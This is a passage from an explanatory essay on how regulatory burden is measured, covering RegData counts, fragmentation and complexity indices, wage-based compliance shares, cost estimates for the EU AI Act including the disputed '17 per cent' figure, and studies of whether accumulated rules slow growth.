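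They also complain that RegData leaves out guidance and state rules. Leaving out guidance is a serious problem because more than half of British Columbia's requirements were in guidance and forms. RegData's team can partly answer both complaints, but not the one about importance. The software is open source and can process guidance documents, and the team has published data on states and other countries.

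The Code also leaves out the court rulings that interpret a rule, the number of inspections and the size of the fines. If a court reads an old duty more strictly, the burden on companies may suddenly double while the count of binding words stays the same. This makes the count especially unsuitable for measuring the burden of liability law.

### From industries to single companies

Two companies in the same industry can face different rules, and two rules with the same number of "musts" can take very different amounts of work. Kalmenovitz, in *Regulatory Intensity and Firm-Specific Exposure*, addresses both problems by studying only paperwork regulations, the federal rules that make people file forms, keep records or disclose information. There were 9,553 such forms in December 2020. They are useful to study because agencies must by law monitor how much work each one causes. The Securities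 and Exchange Commission (SEC), for example, estimated in 2021 that listed companies spend 14.2 million hours a year on Form 10-K, their annual report.

The 10-K also provides the link between companies and rules. The method has three steps:

1. Kalmenovitz compares the vocabulary of a company's 10-K with that of every paperwork regulation. The regulations with the most similar wording become examples of relevant rules for that company, and those with the least similar wording become examples of irrelevant ones. For Boeing, the relevant examples include aviation safety rules, and the irrelevant ones include rules on derivatives trading.
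2. A machine-learning program learns from these examples and classifies all the remaining regulations as relevant or irrelevant to the company.
3. Kalmenovitz adds up the relevant regulations in three ways: their number, the official estimate of how many responses they generate, and the official estimate of the hours they take.

This measure gives much more weight to a rule that takes 1,000 hours to comply with than to one that takes an hour, however many binding words each contains. It also falls when an agency shortens a form. Because it uses the general vocabulary of the report, it doesn't depend on what managers choose to say about regulation.

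The official estimate for a form covers everybody who files it, so the sum of these estimates measures a company's exposure to time-consuming rules, not the hours its own staff work. The method also depends on vocabulary from the start, with no lawyer deciding which examples are relevant, so a rule that applies to a company but uses different language from its annual report could end up in the wrong group. Most privately held companies file no 10-K, so the method can't score them. A ban that involves no paperwork adds nothing to the total.

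Kalmenovitz finds that companies with higher scores spend a larger share of their revenue on overheads, and argues that results like this help validate the measure. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin avoided this kind of test. It is more convincing for overheads than it would be for growth or profits, since hardly anyone expects more paperwork to reduce administrative costs. But a company that expands into a new line of business may take on more overheads and become subject to more rules at the same time. Kalmenovitz acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to separate, because companies and regulators constantly react to each other.

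### Counting agencies

A developer that answers to four authorities may have more trouble than one that answers to a single authority, even if the total length of the rules is the same. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2022) built an index of how widely regulation is spread across authorities and used it to study how fragmentation affects companies' costs and growth. The index can be judged separately from those results.

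They began with Federal Register documents from 1994 to 2019. A topic model, which is a program that finds groups of words that tend to appear together, sorted the text into 100 topics and estimated how much of each document belonged to each topic. Every document names the agency that wrote it. The researchers could therefore work out what share of the words on a topic came from each agency in a given year. They then applied this formula:

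Fragmentation of a topic = 1 − sum over all agencies of (agency's share of the topic's words)²

Economists use the same sum of squares, known as the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, to measure how much a few companies dominate a market. If one agency writes everything on a topic, its share is 1 and the topic's fragmentation is 0. If all 121 agencies in the data wrote equal amounts, fragmentation would be 0.992.

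In the paper's example, the SEC writes 100 words on a topic and the Federal Reserve writes 1,900. Their shares are 5 and 95 per cent, so fragmentation is 1 − (0.05² + 0.95²) = 0.095, which is low because the Federal Reserve covers the topic almost entirely.

The score for a company is a weighted average of these topic scores:

Fragmentation for a company = sum over all topics of (topic's share of the company's annual report × fragmentation of the topic)

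In an invented example, a company devotes 40 per cent of its 10-K to the topic above and 60 per cent to a topic on which three agencies write 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the words. The second topic's fragmentation is 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62. Weighting each topic's fragmentation by its share of the 10-K gives the company a score of 0.4 × 0.095 + 0.6 × 0.62 = 0.41.

Most real topics are more fragmented than the SEC example. Even nuclear materials and aviation safety inspection, which have fairly clear lead agencies, score between 0.34 and 0.38. Freedom of information scores about 0.95, since almost every agency has to deal with it. *Regulatory Fragmentation*, the web page for the data (Volkova, 2024), reports that a company's score correlates only weakly with its size and with the total quantity of regulation. The score therefore adds information that a count of restrictions would miss.

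To validate the index, Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked for Federal Register documents that mention large companies by name. A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's fragmentation score went with a modest 5 per cent rise in the spread of agencies mentioning it. They also searched companies' annual reports for the names of agencies. Here the relationship was positive but statistically significant only among financial companies. They conclude that the two exercises validate the measure, which seems fair for financial companies and somewhat generous for the rest. They point out in their defence that companies often leave out agencies that regulate them, and the two sets of mentions also don't agree well with each other.

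The index can rise when a lead agency becomes less active. Suppose one agency writes 900 words on a topic and another writes 100, which gives a score of 0.18. If the lead agency then cuts its output to 300 words and the other stays at 100, the score rises to 0.375. Companies have less to read and no new regulator, but their measured fragmentation has more than doubled. Something like this may have happened after the 2016 election, when fragmentation rose for energy conservation and endangered species. Kalmenovitz and colleagues think the main environmental agencies had lost funding, which left the remaining oversight spread more widely across agencies.

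The formula also can't distinguish between redundancy, inconsistency and other kinds of overlap, because it depends only on how many words each agency writes. Many of those words aren't rules. Notices, which include announcements of hearings and grants, make up 44 per cent of the text. They also include enforcement actions, so this index picks up some of the enforcement that RegData leaves out.

### Complexity

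A short rule can be harder to follow than a long one. *Measuring Regulatory Complexity* (Colliard and Georg, 2023) addresses this by treating a regulation as a computer program that takes in facts about a bank and returns a decision, such as how much capital the bank must hold. The paper adapts software researchers' existing measures of program complexity to legal text.

Complexity can mean three things in a regulation. The regulation may try to impose many different rules, it may be badly written, or it may take a particular company a lot of work to apply. The same text can require very different amounts of work from a large bank and a small one, for example if most of the rules exempt small banks.

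They then define six measures that a researcher can calculate before a rule takes effect:

- Length is the total number of words.
- Quantity is the number of words that impose a rule, which is essentially what RegData counts.
- The cyclomatic measure counts logical terms such as "if" and "when", each of which creates another path through the rule.
- Potential volume is based on the number of distinct things the reader must keep track of, such as types of loan or borrower.
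- Diversity is the number of different operations in the text.
- Level is potential volume divided by length, and is high when a text is dense with specialist terms.

The study stands out because the researchers tested their measures on people. They generated 38 short sets of instructions in the style of Basel I, a 1988 international agreement on bank capital. Each of 118 finance students received nine of these at random and used them to calculate a figure for an imaginary bank. On average, 68.6 per cent of the answers were correct. Among texts of the same length, adding one rule to the average of about five reduced the share of correct answers to 53.8 per cent. Adding one distinct item to keep track of made correct answers take about 13 seconds longer, compared with an average of 132 seconds.

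Of the five measures other than length, only quantity and potential volume gave useful information that length alone did not. This is the best independent support for RegData's basic idea, since it suggests that counting rules provides information that counting words doesn't. The support is limited because the students were doing arithmetic for bonus marks, so the experiment shows how rules cause mistakes, not what they cost a company. Colliard and Georg also counted binding words more carefully than RegData, which looks for five terms. They found 161 different terms that impose rules in the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis.

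More complexity isn't always worse, because detailed rules can match requirements more closely to risks, as Colliard argues in *Why longer regulations aren't necessarily more complex*. A single capital requirement for every loan would be easy to calculate, but it would treat a loan to a stable government like a loan to a failing company. A complexity score measures the burden of detailed rules but not this benefit.

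### Using attention to measure importance

Calomiris, Mamaysky and Yang judge the importance of regulation from transcripts of earnings calls, the quarterly meetings in which investors question a company's managers. They reason that time on these calls is limited, so people will discuss regulation only if it matters. The method covers guidance, state rules and fear of enforcement, as long as someone mentions them. But managers have reasons to blame regulation for poor results, and investors care more about profits than about whether a rule prevents harm.

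In *Quantifying Deregulation and its Economic Effects*, Federal Reserve economists Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello (2026) apply similar reasoning to newspapers to build an index covering 1960 to 2025. They used a keyword search to select about 611,000 of the roughly 2.5 million articles The New York Times published in that period. GPT-4o-mini, a small, inexpensive OpenAI model now much less capable than the best current models, then read the first 3,000 characters of each selected article. It scored each article on how central deregulation was to the story and how far the proposed measure had progressed, from advocacy to enactment.

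A language model can classify whether an article is about tightening or loosening rules, which a keyword count can't do. For example, an article about a senator who wants looser airline rules and one about consumer groups that want tighter ones both contain the word "regulation". The index also gives a major reform more weight than a technical correction, because newspapers write more about major reforms.

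The authors checked the model against human readers on a random sample of articles and found a correlation of 0.69. They call this strong agreement, though it means the human scores account for slightly less than half of the variation in the model's scores. They also built a second index from Federal Register documents, which moved with the news index but about a year behind it. That lag makes sense if newspapers report a policy before agencies carry it out. But a similar AI method produced both indices, so comparing them wouldn't reveal a mistake the model makes in both kinds of text.

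The keyword search also misses some articles. In a sample of 2,000 that it had rejected, 0.4 per cent discussed deregulation, compared with 5.4 per cent of those it had selected. Because the search rejected three times as many articles as it selected, these rates imply that the index leaves out nearly a fifth of all articles on deregulation. Cascaldi-Garcia and Iacoviello argue that this would distort the trend only if the missing articles were concentrated in particular periods, and they found no sign of that.

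The news index is well suited to studying how the whole economy responds to policy changes, but much less suited to measuring the load on one company. Because it tracks news of change, it reveals little about the rules already in force. Press coverage may also follow political controversy more than cost, and few newspapers would report a small change such as a regulator adding six questions to an incident form.

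### Language models that read the rules

Language models can also search the text of rules. Researchers at Stanford's RegLab built an AI tool that examined 500 million words of state statutes for outdated provisions, according to *How AI is helping states cut through decades of red tape*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. The team has since extended the search to federal and municipal law. One of the team's examples, in The Washington Post's *America Has 3 Billion Words of Legal Code Riddled with 'Policy Sludge'* (2026), is a requirement that the Federal Reserve report to Congress every year on a programme for one-dollar coins, although the government stopped minting the coins for circulation in 2011.

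RegData would give a duty like this the same weight as a duty to test a drug before sale, if both used the word "must" once. A model that processes whole sentences could in principle separate current duties from obsolete ones, recognise exemptions, and identify who has to act, which would fix several of the errors in keyword counts. It would not show how many hours a duty takes, because the text of a rule rarely contains that information. RegLab's work also has a different aim, finding candidates for repeal, and the coin report burdens a government body rather than a company.

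## What do measures in hours, wages and money show?

A company's payroll shows part of what its compliance work costs. If a bank hires forty people to file reports, their wages are a cost of regulation, however long the rules are. Economists have used payroll data to estimate what all rules together cost American businesses. Nobody has done the same for AI developers, so nearly all the figures in debates about AI law are forecasts of what an individual law will cost.

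### The share of wages that pays for compliance

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measure the share of a firm's wage bill that pays for regulatory tasks. They call it the RegIndex. It combines a US Labor Department database, which describes the tasks in each occupation, with survey data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million establishments (single places of business, such as a shop or a plant) from 2002 to 2014. The method has three steps:

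1. The researchers searched 19,636 task descriptions for words such as "regulation" and "statute". They threw out false matches, such as tasks about computer codes, and kept 829.
2. For each occupation, they worked out how much of the job consists of these tasks, giving more weight to tasks that workers and experts rate as important. Compliance officers scored highest, at 34.3 per cent.
3. They multiplied each occupation's score by what the employer pays people in that occupation, added up the results and divided by the total wage bill.

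RegIndex = 100 × sum over all occupations of (regulatory share of the job × wages paid) ÷ total wages

Simkovic and Zhang (2019) give an example in *Measuring Regulation*, an earlier version of the work. An industry has two workers, one paid $20 an hour and the other $40. The first does no regulatory work, and the second spends a quarter of the job on it. Compliance therefore costs $10 of every $60 in wages, or 17 per cent.

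On the most conservative definition, compliance work accounted for 1.59 per cent of all US wages in 2014, or $79 billion. The average firm spent 1.34 per cent of its wages on compliance, which is lower because this average counts every firm equally, whatever its size. A broader definition that includes tax work raises the average firm's share to 3.33 per cent.

The share of wages spent on compliance work has risen slowly. In a research note for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, the RegIndex researchers report that it grew by 0.086 percentage points in the average state between 2005 and 2014, after they adjusted for each state's mix of industries. That is less than nine cents more per $100 of wages. Such slow growth is hard to reconcile with an explosion in compliance work, although the data predate the GDPR and every AI-specific law.

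The burden also depends on firm size. It peaks at firms with about 500 employees, whose share is about 47 per cent higher than that of the smallest firms and 18 per cent higher than that of the largest. Trebbi and colleagues find that small firms escape many requirements, while large ones save money by assigning compliance work to specialists.

### When wages and word counts disagree

RegData, which counts binding words, makes populous states look heavily regulated. Its state totals have a correlation of 0.76 with population, compared with −0.12 for the state version of the wage-based RegIndex. California and Texas are both among the five most regulated states by word count, but they rank 14th and 37th by wages, and the gap between them is only 0.09 per cent of the wage bill.

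A state's word count measures how much its officials have written, so it can show whether the government is adding to its stock of rules. A large state with many industries needs rules for all of them, but a single business has to follow only some, so a ranking of states by total restrictions is a poor guide to where a company would find compliance expensive. Wages are a better measure of what the rules cost a typical employer.

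Four episodes in which the rules for one industry clearly changed are better evidence that the RegIndex is right than its low correlation with population, which a column of random numbers would also have. The RegIndex moved in the expected direction each time, while RegData clearly did so only for hospitals after the 2010 health care reform. Oil and gas is the most informative case because it provides the deregulation test that RegData's creators had lacked. After a 2005 law exempted drilling sites from some environmental rules, the RegIndex for the industry fell, while RegData's count rose.

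Even this case has a weakness. The RegIndex is a share, so it also falls if a company hires many drillers and keeps the same compliance staff. A fast-growing AI developer's RegIndex could fall even while its compliance work increased.

A more serious problem for studying safety teams is that the researchers give each occupation one score and apply it to every firm in every year. Suppose the six testers in the invented company start spending a third of their time on regulators' forms. Hiring a compliance officer would raise the company's RegIndex, but this change wouldn't, because the testers' job titles and salaries stay the same.

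The index also leaves out work that firms send to outside lawyers and consultants, though industry surveys put this at under a tenth of compliance costs in finance and manufacturing. It misses most of the cost of a ban, since a company that drops a product doesn't need anyone to file reports about it. Neither the RegIndex nor RegData measures benefits, and the ProMarket note states that the index can't show whether California regulates too much or Florida too little.

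### The standard cost model

Before a rule exists, there is no payroll to examine, so officials estimate the hours. Many European governments use the standard cost model, which splits a duty into tasks and prices each one:

Yearly cost = sum over all tasks of (hours per task × hourly wage × times per year)

Multiplying the result by the number of businesses affected gives the cost to the economy.

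The best-known use of the model for AI is Renda, Arroyo, Fanni and colleagues' *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence in Europe* (2021), which the European Commission ordered while it was drafting the AI Act. For five requirements that the Commission was considering for high-risk systems, the researchers estimated how many minutes each task would take, such as checking data or holding meetings, and priced the time at €32 an hour. Some tasks don't happen every year, so they counted an inspection by the authorities as half an inspection a year. They then added the cost of new staff and purchases.

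| Requirement | Hours | Cost of those hours | New staff and purchases | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86.3 | €2,763 | – | €2,763 |
| Documents and records | 37.2 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113.3 | €3,627 | – | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27.0 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79.2 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
| **Total for one AI system** | **343.0** | **€10,977** | **€18,300** | **€29,277** |

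The result is only as accurate as the guesses used to calculate it. Most experts at a workshop thought the researchers' €32 wage was too low for AI specialists.

Nearly two thirds of the €29,277 total is for human oversight and robustness, including part of a data scientist's salary and €5,000 for outside experts to test the system's security by attacking it. A critic who calls the whole amount red tape is therefore counting security testing as red tape.

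The model values an hour at what the company pays for it. The invented safety team's four files take eight person-weeks, or 320 hours, which cost €10,240 at €32 an hour and about €100,000 at ten times that wage. Either sum is tiny for a company that trains frontier models, yet the files take up a third of the time the team has for testing before release.

### Where the "17 per cent" comes from

Many articles about AI regulation report that compliance adds 17 per cent to the cost of AI. The number comes from the €29,277 in the table above, which is 17.2 per cent of €170,000, the amount Renda and colleagues assumed a typical AI system is worth.

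Renda and colleagues calculated the 17 per cent by comparing one year of compliance costs with the whole value of the system, assuming the company was doing none of the required work already. When they allowed for existing good practice, the figure fell to 11 per cent, though they assumed the size of that allowance based on how much data each industry uses. The 17 per cent would be higher if it included certification by an outside body, which they estimated at €16,800 to €23,000 per system.

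The number became famous through the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that Haataja and Bryson call a "high-profile US lobbyist" in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act*. Mueller announced the centre's estimate in 2021 in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The estimate can be reconstructed from the higher of the two forecasts used by Renda and colleagues, which put European AI investment for 2021–2025 at €182 billion. Seventeen per cent of that is €31 billion.

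CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the original study, disputed the headline number in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). The Act's main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10 per cent of all AI systems, and most companies already do some of what the law requires. With both corrections, the study's yearly figures add up to at most €2.4 billion over the same five years, about a thirteenth of the headline number.

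CEPS also disputed the claim that a small business could pay €400,000 for one high-risk product. Most of that sum is the one-off cost of setting up a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to control how it makes its products. Only companies without such a system would have to pay this cost. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that Mueller defended counting it. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already have such a system.

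CEPS was defending its own work, but it is right about the €31 billion. The dispute over quality management is less settled, since a young company may well have no quality management system. CEPS also concedes that researchers could reasonably challenge the 10 per cent assumption. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) gave a lower estimate than either think tank, at up to 4–5 per cent of investment in high-risk AI, plus 2–5 per cent for verification.

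The figure kept spreading after the correction. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), a paper in favour of automating compliance, puts the cost of the AI Act at up to 17 per cent of an AI system's total expense. It cites the CEPS clarification for this but leaves out the conditions. A January 2026 opinion piece in Fortune cites the 17 per cent as an "industry estimate" in an argument against American state laws, which Renda and colleagues did not study.

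No company has yet had to pay the costs behind the 17 per cent estimate, because the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The estimate is for a plan that predates the first draft of the AI Act. It doesn't cover the duties for general-purpose models, which are the part of the Act that binds frontier developers now.

The Fortune piece also describes PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle startup that budgeted $10,000 to comply with American AI rules and paid more than $344,000 per project. The figures come from Kennedy School Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, which draws on first-hand experience with the company. The projects it describes were in China, Japan and an unnamed European city. The Japanese costs include $500,000 for promotion, marketing and preparing materials to win officials over.

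The European project is the most interesting of the three for safety. Before a pilot, the company had to plan how to reduce risk in 40 different scenarios. It had set aside 20 person-days, but the work took 400 and cost $200,000. The authors count this as a compliance cost that pulled engineers away from development. But the work may also have made the driverless vehicle safer, because engineers had to decide what it should do in each scenario.

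### Other estimates of hours

California's official forecast was that its privacy regulations would cost about $3.4 billion in the first year. Economists from a Berkeley consultancy and California State University prepared it for the state. About $2 billion was for cybersecurity audits. Rules on automated decisions accounted for $835 million and risk assessments for $207 million, so quoting the full sum as the cost of AI regulation overstates that cost several times over. The state narrowed the rules before adopting them, so this forecast, like the European one, is for a draft.

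Based on conversations with industry, the economists assumed that a business would need 120 hours for its first risk assessment. At an average wage of $56.40 an hour, this comes to $6,768. For the rules on automated decisions, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming, based largely on their own judgement.

Official estimates of the time and money spent on paperwork can be badly wrong in either direction. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 such estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Kalmenovitz's firm-level measure adds up estimates of this kind, so it has the same problem.

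Language models can produce a cheap second estimate, but not yet a reliable one. In March 2025 an American analyst prompted ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours for the same Californian rules. All three gave higher figures than the state. Their agreement is weak evidence that officials underestimate the work, because the models had no timesheets and were trained on much the same text, a good deal of it by law firms and trade associations that have reasons to stress the cost.

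The only estimate that deals directly with overlapping AI rules comes from Canada. Etemad (2026), in *SCITUS*, reports on five federal bodies, five provincial bodies and five private companies. Organisations that assessed an AI system separately for each jurisdiction needed 192 to 256 person-hours per system. They produced three to five sets of documents that shared 60 to 70 per cent of their content.

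These figures would be the best available measure of redundancy in AI compliance if they were reliable, but Etemad's methods section covers the analysis of legal texts and doesn't explain how the 15 organisations were chosen or how their hours were recorded. The numbers also look calculated rather than measured. Three to four weeks for each of four jurisdictions makes 12 to 16 weeks, and both ends of the hours range work out to exactly 16 hours a week. The paper disclaims empirical validation, and Etemad's company develops a framework for combining the assessments, so it benefits if separate ones look wasteful.

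Even if the overlap is real, removing it would save a smaller percentage of the hours than the percentage of content that overlaps. Suppose four files of equal length share 65 per cent of their content and the hours are proportional to the content. Writing the shared part once instead of four times would save about half the hours, because somebody would still have to write that part once and the other 35 per cent of each file.

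### What would this mean for a frontier developer?

No frontier developer appears to have published what it spends on compliance. According to the Kennedy School Review article, such costs stay hidden because accounting standards don't require a company to disclose them unless they are large enough to matter to investors, and because the hours engineers spend answering regulators' questions go into the accounts as research and development.

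The closest thing to an official figure is an estimate for a federal rule proposed in 2024 under an executive order that Donald Trump has since revoked. The rule would have required developers of the most advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department estimated that this would take a total of 5,000 hours a year for at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three business groups, including CCIA, objected that the estimate was far too low.

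They may have been right, but the cost would still be small for a large developer. At the rate of about $100 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, 333 hours cost roughly $33,500. The large-developer duties in the state frontier laws start at $500 million in annual revenue. Ten duties like this one, each taking ten times as long as the official estimate, would cost a company at that threshold about $3.4 million a year, or 0.7 per cent of its revenue.

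The same ten duties would take 33,300 hours, a year's work for 16 full-time employees. Large firms in the RegIndex data tend to hire compliance specialists, and a company with thousands of staff could hire 16. The six testers in the invented company wouldn't have that many hours between them.

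## Do piled-up rules cost more than the sum of their parts?

Multiplying the cost of one reporting duty by ten gives the right total only if the tenth duty costs as much as the first. Many critics of regulation think the tenth costs more, because a company has to fit it around the other nine. QuantGov's *Regulatory Accumulation*, by the team behind RegData, describes the burden of accumulated rules as "greater than the mere sum" of their individual burdens. If so, adding up separate estimates understates the total even when every estimate is accurate.

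A company's total burden normally grows with the number of rules whether or not this claim is true, so growth in the total is no evidence for it. The claim is about interaction, which for two rules is:

Interaction cost = cost of meeting both rules together − (cost of meeting A alone + cost of meeting B alone)

A positive result means that the pair costs more than its parts, and a negative result means that it costs less.

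### How one rule changes the cost of another

A hypothetical developer has to keep records of chats so that investigators can reconstruct incidents. Complying with this rule alone would take three days of engineering, because the engineers could store everything. Complying with only a privacy rule that limits how long the company can hold personal data would take two days, because the engineers could set every chat to delete itself after a week. Under both rules, neither approach is legal, so the engineers have to build a tool that removes personal details and keeps the rest, which takes 20 days. The interaction between the rules adds 20 − (3 + 2) = 15 days of work, which neither regulator's estimate would include.

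Each additional rule may remove one of the ways a company can respond to a new cost (economists call these margins of adjustment). In the speech *Regulations, the Supply Side, and Monetary Policy*, US Federal Reserve governor Miran (2026) gives the example of a rule that makes a company's supplies more expensive. The company might normally save money by cutting staff, but other rules can make that difficult.

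The economists Mandel and Carew (2013) claim that the harm from rules compounds with each one added. In *Regulatory Improvement Commission*, written for the Progressive Policy Institute, a centrist Democratic think tank, they compare rules to road works. Drivers can avoid one closed road, but enough closures bring a city to a standstill, even if every repair was worth making. They support their claim with analogies and cases, not measurements.

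One of their cases is a car dealer in Virginia who planned a building with 35 environmentally friendly features. County planners recommended refusing permission because the building lacked a private green certificate, and the dealer reportedly needed 20 meetings to get approval. But the county didn't require the certificate, so the case is mostly about officials asking for something outside the rules. A better case is the 1975 federal law that set national efficiency standards for appliances, which led to a conflict its drafters couldn't have foreseen. Decades later, a court blocked Albuquerque's green building code because it conflicted with that law, while another court upheld a similar code in Washington State.

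Interaction can also reduce the combined burden of rules. If a safety team needs five days to describe its training data for one regulator, it may need only one more to adapt the description for another. The two files then take six days instead of ten, so the interaction cost is minus four days. Similarly, a company's compliance department, set up for one law, can take on the next. Trebbi and colleagues' finding that large firms save money through specialists fits this pattern.

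The combined cost of several rules depends heavily on how they overlap. Redundant rules should cost at most about the sum of their separate costs, since at worst a company repeats all the work. Inconsistent rules can cost far more than that, because the cheapest way to comply with one may break another.

### The growth studies

Most economists who study accumulation test a looser claim, that economies grow more slowly as rules pile up. The Mercatus Center's $4 trillion estimate comes from *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* by Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto. According to the abstract on QuantGov's page, they studied 22 US industries from 1977 to 2012, measuring the rules on each with RegData. They fitted the data to a model in which growth comes from innovation, then reran it with regulation held at its 1980 level. They concluded that regulation had slowed growth by about 0.8 per cent a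 year, and that the economy would otherwise have been nearly 25 per cent larger by 2012, a difference of about $13,000 per person.

The final figure is large because a small annual loss compounds for 32 years. If the true loss were 0.4 per cent a year, the gap in 2012 would be about 14 per cent, which would cut the $4 trillion roughly in half. Annual growth effects are very hard to measure that precisely.

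QuantGov also lists a study of operating costs by Richards and Fullenbaum, who estimate that average growth in regulation adds 3.3 percentage points a year to the cost of producing a unit of output. The effect is strongest in the year a rule passes and again four to five years later, when compliance dates tend to arrive. The timing is plausible, but the size of the effect is less so, because at that rate regulation alone would double operating costs in about 21 years.

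Dawson and Seater (2008), in *Federal Regulation and Aggregate Economic Growth*, used a longer period and a cruder measure, the number of pages in the Code of Federal Regulations. They found that regulation had substantially reduced growth in output and productivity. In the version published in 2013, they estimated the reduction at about two percentage points a year between 1949 and 2005. By their calculation, US output in 2011 would have been $53.9 trillion instead of $15.1 trillion if regulation had stayed at its 1949 level. The first figure is about three and a half times the second, and it is hard to believe that new federal rules made that much difference.

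The economists Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2017), in *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?*, object that data from a single country over time can show causation only under strong assumptions. Regulatory page counts rose for decades, but so did many other things that might affect growth. Sinclair and Vesey, writing for George Washington University's centre for regulatory studies, add that it is extremely difficult to know what would have happened without the rules. The longer the period studied, the more the answer depends on assumptions about how the economy would have developed without them.

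Statistics Canada's *Regulatory Accumulation, Business Dynamism and Economic Growth in Canada* (2025) avoids some of these problems by comparing individual firms over 15 years. It uses a count of federal requirements that the consulting firm KPMG developed with Canada's transport ministry. The count rose by 37 per cent, from about 234,000 in 2006 to 321,000 in 2021. The study estimates how the number of requirements in an industry relates to its firms' growth over the next three years.

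The increase in requirements was associated with 1.7 percentage points less growth in business output and 1.3 points less growth in employment. Investment growth was 9 per cent lower, with a larger effect on small firms, and fewer firms entered or left their industries. If the 1.7 points cover the whole period, as the wording suggests, output growth was only about 0.1 points a year lower.

Even this smaller estimate may be too high. The equation for firms' growth adjusts for how much of its capacity industry was using, but it doesn't adjust for each year separately. Requirements rose nearly every year, so the estimate could include the effects of other things that slowed Canadian firms at the same time, such as the fall in oil prices after 2014. A higher count also doesn't always mean tighter regulation. Statistics Canada gives the example of airlines, which faced more safety and customer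 service rules even as the government made it easier for new domestic carriers to enter the market.

The Canadian equation also can't detect interaction between rules. It multiplies the number of requirements by a single coefficient, which assumes that one more requirement has the same effect on an industry that already has a hundred as on one that has ten thousand. The study could therefore find that rules are costly on average even if no rule made another more expensive.

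Policymakers use estimates like these despite their weaknesses. In a speech, Miran cites a finding that 1 per cent more federal regulation of an industry goes with about a 0.1 per cent rise in its consumer prices. He combines this with a forecast that the US government will remove 30 per cent of its regulatory restrictions by 2030, and calculates a 3 per cent reduction in consumer prices, which he uses to argue for lower interest rates. The forecast assumes that the government will remove more than 60,000 restrictions a year. By McLaughlin's count, the total fell by only 9,751 in the first year of Donald Trump's second presidency.

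Miran also reports that Kalmenovitz's measure, which is based on paperwork, fell by nearly 25 per cent in 2025. McLaughlin's count of restrictions fell by less than 1 per cent over roughly the same period. When estimates of how much regulation changed in a year differ this widely, researchers are unlikely to agree on how it affected growth.

### A test that found no effect

Supporters of the accumulation argument often compare rules to pebbles in a stream, each harmless alone but together enough to dam it. Goldschlag and Tabarrok connect this image to the economist Mancur Olson's theory that interest groups in a stable society slowly multiply, and each wins rules that protect its position. Each rule might pass a cost-benefit test, but together they make it hard for new businesses to compete.

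They tested this idea with RegData. Both were at George Mason University, home of the Mercatus Center, so they had no obvious reason to play down the cost of regulation. They wanted to know why Americans were starting fewer businesses. The annual startup rate fell from 13.7 per cent in 1980 to 11.7 per cent just before the 2008 recession, while federal regulation increased.

If regulation caused the decline, the decline should have been steepest in the industries that gained the most rules. Goldschlag and Tabarrok found no measurable relationship, even after allowing for delayed effects, rules that fall on suppliers, and errors in the RegData index. They also note that a World Bank score for how easy it is to start a business in the United States barely changed between 2004 and 2016.

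One explanation is that some rules help new firms. Hygiene inspections, for example, may make diners more willing to try an unfamiliar restaurant. Another explanation is that regulation makes an industry smaller without changing how often firms enter or leave it, in which case the growth studies could still be right. A comparison between industries would also miss any effect that slowed all of them equally. Even so, the finding is a serious problem for the stronger versions of the pebble argument, which predict fewer new businesses where rules have piled up most.

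Sinclair and Vesey cite a 1985 Congressional Budget Office study that also found no statistical relationship between environmental regulation and overall US productivity.

### When several agencies regulate the same subject

Kalmenovitz and colleagues come closest to testing whether rules interact, because they adjust for the quantity of regulation. Their fragmentation index measures how widely the topics that matter to a company are spread across federal agencies. If the costs of rules simply added up, the same amount of text should cost a company the same whether one agency or five wrote it.

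They also considered whether fragmentation might help companies, since a company with several regulators could lobby the most sympathetic one or follow the most lenient rules. To find out, they used about 60,000 annual observations of listed US companies from 1995 to 2019 and looked at what happened to a company after its fragmentation score rose. Their strictest tests also removed trends that affected the company's whole industry.

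Fragmentation turned out to be costly. These results are for a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's score:

- Overheads rose by about one cent for every dollar of assets, from an average of about 27 cents.
- Sales growth fell by about four percentage points, from an average of about 11 per cent.
- Productivity and profitability both fell, but by no more than about a twentieth of a standard deviation.
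- The number of listed competitors fell by about six, as fewer companies entered the industry and more left. The typical company had 26.

In the 2025 Journal of Finance version, Kalmenovitz and colleagues add that small firms become more likely to leave an industry.

Companies with higher fragmentation also employed more people relative to their assets. Drexel LeBow, the business school of one of the researchers, says this is consistent with companies having to hire staff to meet extra requirements. That is plausible, but the ratio would also rise if a company kept the same staff while its assets grew more slowly, and asset growth did fall by more than five percentage points. Slower asset growth could also account for the whole extra cent of overheads, even if the company spent no more than before.

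Cause and effect are also uncertain. The researchers tried to use sudden changes in fragmentation as a natural experiment but found none that were large enough and affected enough companies. Their evidence is correlations with careful controls, which is stronger than a national time series but weaker than an experiment.

### Is inconsistency worse than redundancy?

Kalmenovitz and colleagues then looked at why fragmentation harms companies. Agencies write nearly 80 per cent of Federal Register documents alone and the rest jointly. Agencies that write a rule together are unlikely to contradict each other, so if inconsistency is the problem, fragmentation should do less harm to companies whose main topics are mostly regulated by joint documents. The table gives the results from the 2022 draft.

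| Outcome | Effect of fragmentation where agencies mostly write jointly | Is the difference statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Profitability | About half as large | Yes |
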